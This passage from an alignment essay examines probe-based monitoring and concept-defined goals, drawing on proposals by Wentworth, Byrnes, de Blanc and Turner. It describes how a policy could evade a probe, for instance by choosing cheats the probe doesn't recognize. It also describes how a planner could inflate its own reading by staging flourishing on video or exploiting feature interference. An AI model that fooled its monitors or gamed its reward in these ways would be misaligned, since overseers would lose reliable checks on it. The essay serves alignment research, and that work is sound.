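If training rotates all the activation vectors together, w_θ rotates with them and every reading stays the same, so rotation, the simplest way to evade a fixed probe, doesn't work. But doubling the length of every activation vector multiplies all the readings by four, so the vectors would need a fixed length. The labelled statements also constrain only how the policy represents similar texts. The policy could represent its own false claims differently, or in a non-linear form, as the commenter acknowledges.

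### Routing the gradient

Another commenter on the post proposes gradient routing, which applies the gradient from a particular kind of training to only some of a network's weights. A developer could use rewards from internal readings to update the weights responsible for desires but not those responsible for beliefs, as in Byrnes's picture of the brain. But language models may have no such division, and nobody knows whether a developer could create one without making the model less capable.

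A cruder version, which needs no such division, uses the probe's reward to update only the layers above the one it reads. If the probe reads layer 20, h(y) then cannot change for any given text, because the activations there depend only on the text and on the weights up to that layer. This has the same effect as a frozen reader but doesn't require a second model. It also has the same gaps, since the policy can still exploit the probe through its text, and the upper layers can learn computations that a probe at layer 20 cannot read. If other training continues to update the lower layers, ordinary drift returns.

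Blocking part of a gradient doesn't remove the incentive behind it. McGrath gives the example of training data that teaches arithmetic in pirate speech. A developer who wants only the arithmetic might remove the pirate component from the gradient at one layer, but McGrath says this works very poorly because the network learns to talk like a pirate using its other layers. Similarly, if a model's beliefs are protected, a reward for undetected cheating could train the remaining weights to choose cheats that the probe doesn't recognize.

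## Proposals to define an agent's goal by a learned concept

In the experiments so far, developers used readings to choose a model's outputs or to train it. Some theorists have proposed a more ambitious use, in which an agent predicts the results of many possible plans and uses one of its own learned concepts, such as "people are flourishing", to choose which plan to carry out. These proposals come from essays and thought experiments, and the main ones don't discuss overlapping feature directions, although the overlaps matter for all of them.

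### Values about things nobody observes

People care about things that they infer rather than perceive. Our eyes receive only light, but we care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) models a person as an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world could be. Wentworth argues that most of the function's inputs are latent variables.

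An AI that maximizes the person's estimates can go badly wrong, because the person wants others to be happy and not just to look happy. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. If the pictures leave out a mass killing in an obscure country, the person ranks that world as highly as one without the killing. If the pictures include news footage of mass graves, the person ranks it low. The AI may then conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

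To do better, the AI has to maximize utility at the true values of the latent variables, so it needs to know what those variables correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence the pointers problem. It has no solution for some variables, such as the happiness of ghosts. Trees are easier because they are a repeating pattern, and examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an AI with a very different model of the world would have a reason to learn the category of trees.

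A feature is a plausible target for such a pointer because it is already part of the AI's model. But its activation is still an estimate of flourishing. Defining the goal as high activation replaces the person's estimate with the network's. The network's estimate may be better informed, but it can also be wrong.

### Retargeting a search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes using a learned concept directly as an AI's goal. It assumes that the AI has a concept close to what the designers want, such as "what the user intends". It also assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search, which can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it. The designers would find both and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

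Wentworth thinks the designers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's own "concept-language" instead of finding it ready-made. He also thinks they would have to repeat the rewiring during training, so that the AI doesn't become capable while its search still has the wrong goal. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

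The essay doesn't specify what it means to point a search at a concept, and two possible meanings lead to very different goals when the concept is a feature. The search could use the concept as a description of the goal and look for plans expected to make people flourish. It could instead maximize the concept's activation, in which case activation caused by interference would count toward the goal as much as activation caused by flourishing.

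Commenters on the essay questioned whether AIs will have a search that designers can retarget. Considering every possible plan takes far too long, so efficient systems rely on shortcuts, and many shortcuts suit only one goal. A chess engine's table of solved endgames, for example, is useless if the new goal is to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment instead of the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful guide to any destination. He added that people apply the same problem-solving ability to very different tasks, such as finding emergency housing and running online events. He would replace only the top-level goal and let the search set its own subgoals.

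One commenter expected an AI to consider perhaps ten plans, or a million, and thought that most of the work would be generating them. If so, shortcuts learned for the old goal would still determine which plans the agent considers, and the new reading would only choose among them. This would make the agent less capable, but it would also make interference less of a problem, because choosing among a few existing plans exploits a reading's errors much less than a directed search does.

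### Giving a concept a high value

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, Byrnes (2023) proposes a different method for agents in which one part learns a model of the world and another assigns a value to each thought. The designers would find the activations associated with "human flourishing" and give them an extremely high value, perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The agent would then favour thoughts and plans that involve flourishing. Byrnes compares this to a person who hears their hero call the moon wonderful and starts to like anything that involves the moon, from trading cards to spaceflight.

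As a simplification, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts. The value of a moon poster comes from parts such as "the moon" and "poster on a wall", with weights that depend on what the agent attends to. If the value function is a linear function u·h of the activation vector, it has the same form as a probe's reading. Setting the value of every other concept to zero then requires u to be perpendicular to every other feature direction. As with a probe, this is impossible once those directions span the space, so other concepts would keep small, unintended positive or negative values.

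The designers also have to find the right activations. They could show the AI videos and record which neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing", but those neurons might represent a person saying the words rather than the concept. Byrnes suggests checking when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. He chooses flourishing over a concept like "I am being helpful" partly because finding the latter would require catching the AI being sincerely helpful, and its actions don't reveal whether it is sincere.

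An agent that values only flourishing would have to work out from scratch why it should recharge its battery. Byrnes would therefore let the agent gradually come to place some value on useful steps themselves, but it might eventually pursue them at the expense of flourishing. He says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) gives a more optimistic assessment and lists the plan as one of two that deserve more attention.

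### Carrying a goal to a new model of the world

An agent that keeps learning may replace the concepts its designers used to define its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined, it no longer has a way to evaluate its goal.

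De Blanc's solution is to use a map φ to translate states in the agent's new model into states in its old one. If U gives the utility of each old state, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If the map is uncertain, it gives a probability for each old state, and the agent takes the average utility weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. This should match the new model's prediction. The best pair of maps minimizes the total KL divergence in both directions, for predicted states and for predicted observations.

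De Blanc tested this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle one of the five squares about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end kept its utility of 1 and the other squares got 0, as hoped. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models.

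A goal defined by a feature is harder to translate, partly because the feature's reading has no upper limit. In de Blanc's method, the utility of a new state is an average of old utilities, so it can't exceed the old maximum. If the agent had valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle square would get about 1.5. To translate a feature, designers could use texts that both networks have processed to fit a matrix A that converts the new network's activation vector h′ into an approximation of the old network's. The translated reading, w·Ah′, would be about right on those texts, but for an unfamiliar state it could be far above any reading the old network produced.

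The scale of the reading is also arbitrary, which matters more when the agent has to take risks. Suppose one plan is certain to give a reading of 4, and another has an equal chance of giving 0 or 10. The risky plan has the higher average, 5. But if the designers convert each reading R into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−R)), the safe plan scores 0.98 and the risky one averages 0.75. The designers can't tell which scale is right from labels that record only whether people are flourishing.

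De Blanc also suggests that designers might specify utilities for only some states and let the agent generalize to the rest. A probe does this automatically, because its formula returns a number for every activation vector, even one that makes no sense as a description of people's lives. When several combinations of features produce the same vector, they all get the same reading. Because that reading is a single number, it can't represent uncertainty as De Blanc's map can by spreading probability over several old states.

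A concept can also split as the agent learns more, and Byrnes has no method for controlling what happens then. Suppose "flourishing" splits into "healthy" and "satisfied with life", whose directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the value function's direction u is a unit vector in the same plane. If u overlaps with "healthy" by 0.9, it overlaps with "satisfied with life" by 0.44. The agent would then give up two units of satisfaction to gain one unit of health, a trade-off set by the geometry rather than chosen by anyone.

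### A planner that maximizes a flourishing reading

Suppose an agent manages a city's budget. Its world model predicts the outcome of each plan and represents that outcome as an activation vector h. The agent carries out the plan with the highest R = w·h, where w is a probe for "people are flourishing". The figures below are invented to show how the probe might score three plans.

| Plan | From flourishing | From a correlated property | From interference | Reading |
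|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open clinics where many people are ill | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Pay people to say on video that they are flourishing | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Stage a strange mixture of unrelated events | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The planner can raise the probe's reading by making people flourish, as the clinics do, or by exploiting a property correlated with flourishing. If the probe's training examples came from videos in which people talked about flourishing, the probe may partly detect the talking, and paying for more talk is cheaper than curing diseases. Better training examples could correct this error.

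The planner can benefit from interference if it can imagine outcomes that activate the right mixture of features. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, nearly 700 overlap with the target by more than 0.05. An outcome that activates 100 of these at strength 1 gains at least 5 from interference, compared with the usual 0.16 for 100 features chosen without regard to the target. It is unknown whether any real plan for a city could produce such a mixture. But the reading depends on how the agent represents the outcome, which in Byrnes's picture varies with what the agent attends to. The planner might therefore raise the reading of the clinic plan by focusing on the brass band at the opening ceremony, without changing anything about the clinics.

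The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to find the video plan or the strange mixture. Suppose its usual method of generating plans produces the video plan once in a thousand attempts and the mixture once in a million. If it considers ten plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding the video plan and almost no chance of finding the mixture. If it considers a million, it will almost certainly find the video plan and has a 63% chance of finding the mixture. A planner that repeatedly adjusts its best plan to raise the reading could find either much sooner.

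The last route is to change the network that produces the reading. If the agent's goal is to get high readings in the future, it can retrain the network to return them. But if the current network scores the predicted outcome, this plan gets a low score, because it leads to a city where people aren't flourishing and the agent only believes they are. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to be fooled into thinking that it is a paper disc on their ceiling.

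A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that people do something similar all the time, for example when they avoid every conflict and call it harmony. An agent that can't tell flourishing from the appearance of it will protect the appearance, so Byrnes's argument works only as far as the agent's learned concept currently distinguishes the two. The argument also doesn't rule out ordinary learning changing the representation, which can happen without the planner seeking it.

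### Does an agent need an evaluator that can't be fooled?

The city example illustrates the general objection that an agent searching for the highest-scoring plan will find the errors in any imperfect evaluator. Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, accepts this for agents that aim for a high score, but argues that an agent's values don't have to work that way.

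Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about doing what she would rate as hard work, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, which would gain him nothing if he cared about working hard. Turner thinks of values as many small influences on decisions, such as a tendency to reach for candy when hungry. A person can lose one of these tendencies and still like candy. On this view, searching for whatever most excites the candy-related neurons would probably turn up something bizarre, even though the person values candy.

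An agent's values also influence what it thinks about. Turner describes an agent that wants to make diamonds and considers simulating a very persuasive superintelligence to get ideas. The agent predicts that the simulation might trick it into approving a plan that produces no diamonds, so it looks for ideas elsewhere. It will still choose some plans because it overrates them, but Turner expects these errors to be fairly small because the agent is trying to avoid them.

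This answers part of the objection, because an agent that wants people to flourish has no reason to look for strange mixtures of features for their own sake. But it can still find errors in its evaluation without looking for them. In Turner's rough sketch of a planning algorithm, the agent samples five changes to its current plan, accepts one if the predicted outcome gets a better evaluation, and repeats until it finds no further improvement. Over thousands of rounds, this comes close to hill climbing on the evaluation, and most of the gain may be error if the error is easier to increase than the target. The agent protects itself by proposing sensible changes and thinking about where its search is heading.

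Vivek Hebbar, in a comment that Turner quotes, suggests how this thinking could work. The evaluator gives a low score to the plan "search very widely and carry out whatever gets the highest score", because it predicts that the search would turn up something that only looks good. The evaluator then needs to be right about wide searches, but it doesn't need to recognize each misleading plan. An agent that knew about interference in general could limit its searches for this reason.

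Reflection doesn't help if the agent learned the wrong value. If training made it value people saying that they are flourishing, the video plan achieves what it values. Designers still have to make sure that the agent learns the right concept, whether or not it treats that concept as a score to maximize.

Another commenter thought that Turner's reply applies only to immature agents. Suppose the boy's school moves online and he goes to live on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. His classroom habits no longer help him much, but he can make "working hard" an explicit goal and plan how to avoid the new distractions. The commenter expects highly capable agents to do this with all their values and eventually to combine them into one utility function, whose errors they would then exploit. Someone argued in reply that the boy would have to choose the explicit goal on the basis of his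 existing values, which would still govern it, and that few people give up their ordinary commitments when they adopt an ethical theory.

This disagreement is about what future agents will be like, and experiments on current probes can't settle it. Turner's reply supports Byrnes's plan more than it supports a search that maximizes a feature's activation, which is the kind of agent Turner warns against. Byrnes's agent uses the value of a thought to decide what to do, without aiming to have highly valued thoughts. Interference can still lead the agent to choose a bad plan, but the agent doesn't seek out interference.

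### What the proposals would need

Each proposal first needs a concept clear enough to serve as a goal. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that an AI may well have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but that these could be very fuzzy. Byrnes hasn't claimed to have solved this, and his end-of-year review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), still presents the 2023 plan as an example of one of his "two sketchy plans". Other goals it mentions for this kind of plan include obeying the law and inventing a better solar cell. A better solar cell would be easier to check than flourishing, since engineers can measure its output without relying on the agent's concepts.

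A retargeted search that maximizes an activation needs a bound on the activation's worst error. Suppose the activation differs from the true value by at most ε for every plan the search can reach. It may overstate the chosen plan's value by up to ε and understate the best plan's value by up to ε, so the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best. If ε is 0.5 and the best plan is worth 3, the chosen plan is worth at least 2. If ε is 5, the size of the error in the strange mixture, the guaranteed minimum falls to −7, which is too low to be useful.

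Garg and colleagues found how many dimensions linear probes need to work on every sparse input, which shows how demanding such a bound is. Having enough dimensions would limit only the errors from interference, and a probe could still respond to a property correlated with the concept.

Byrnes's plan depends more on a stable representation because the agent continues to learn after the designers edit it. They have to make the edit after the agent has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to undermine them. They could regularly check on a set of labelled situations that the edited direction still separates flourishing from misery. This would detect drift in familiar cases but not in situations that nobody has labelled. Separating beliefs from desires, which Byrnes discussed in 2026, would stop rewards from distorting the concept, but the agent could still revise it as it learned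 about the world.

An agent of the kind Turner describes needs a limit on search that covers its whole working life. Suppose the agent greatly overrates one plan in a million. If it considers 1,000 plans for each decision, it has only a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan in one decision, but a 63% chance over 1,000 decisions. Turner expects a reflective agent to keep its searches within safe limits, because it would predict that wider searches lead to worse results. To do this, the agent has to estimate how common such errors are, including in kinds of plan it has never tried.
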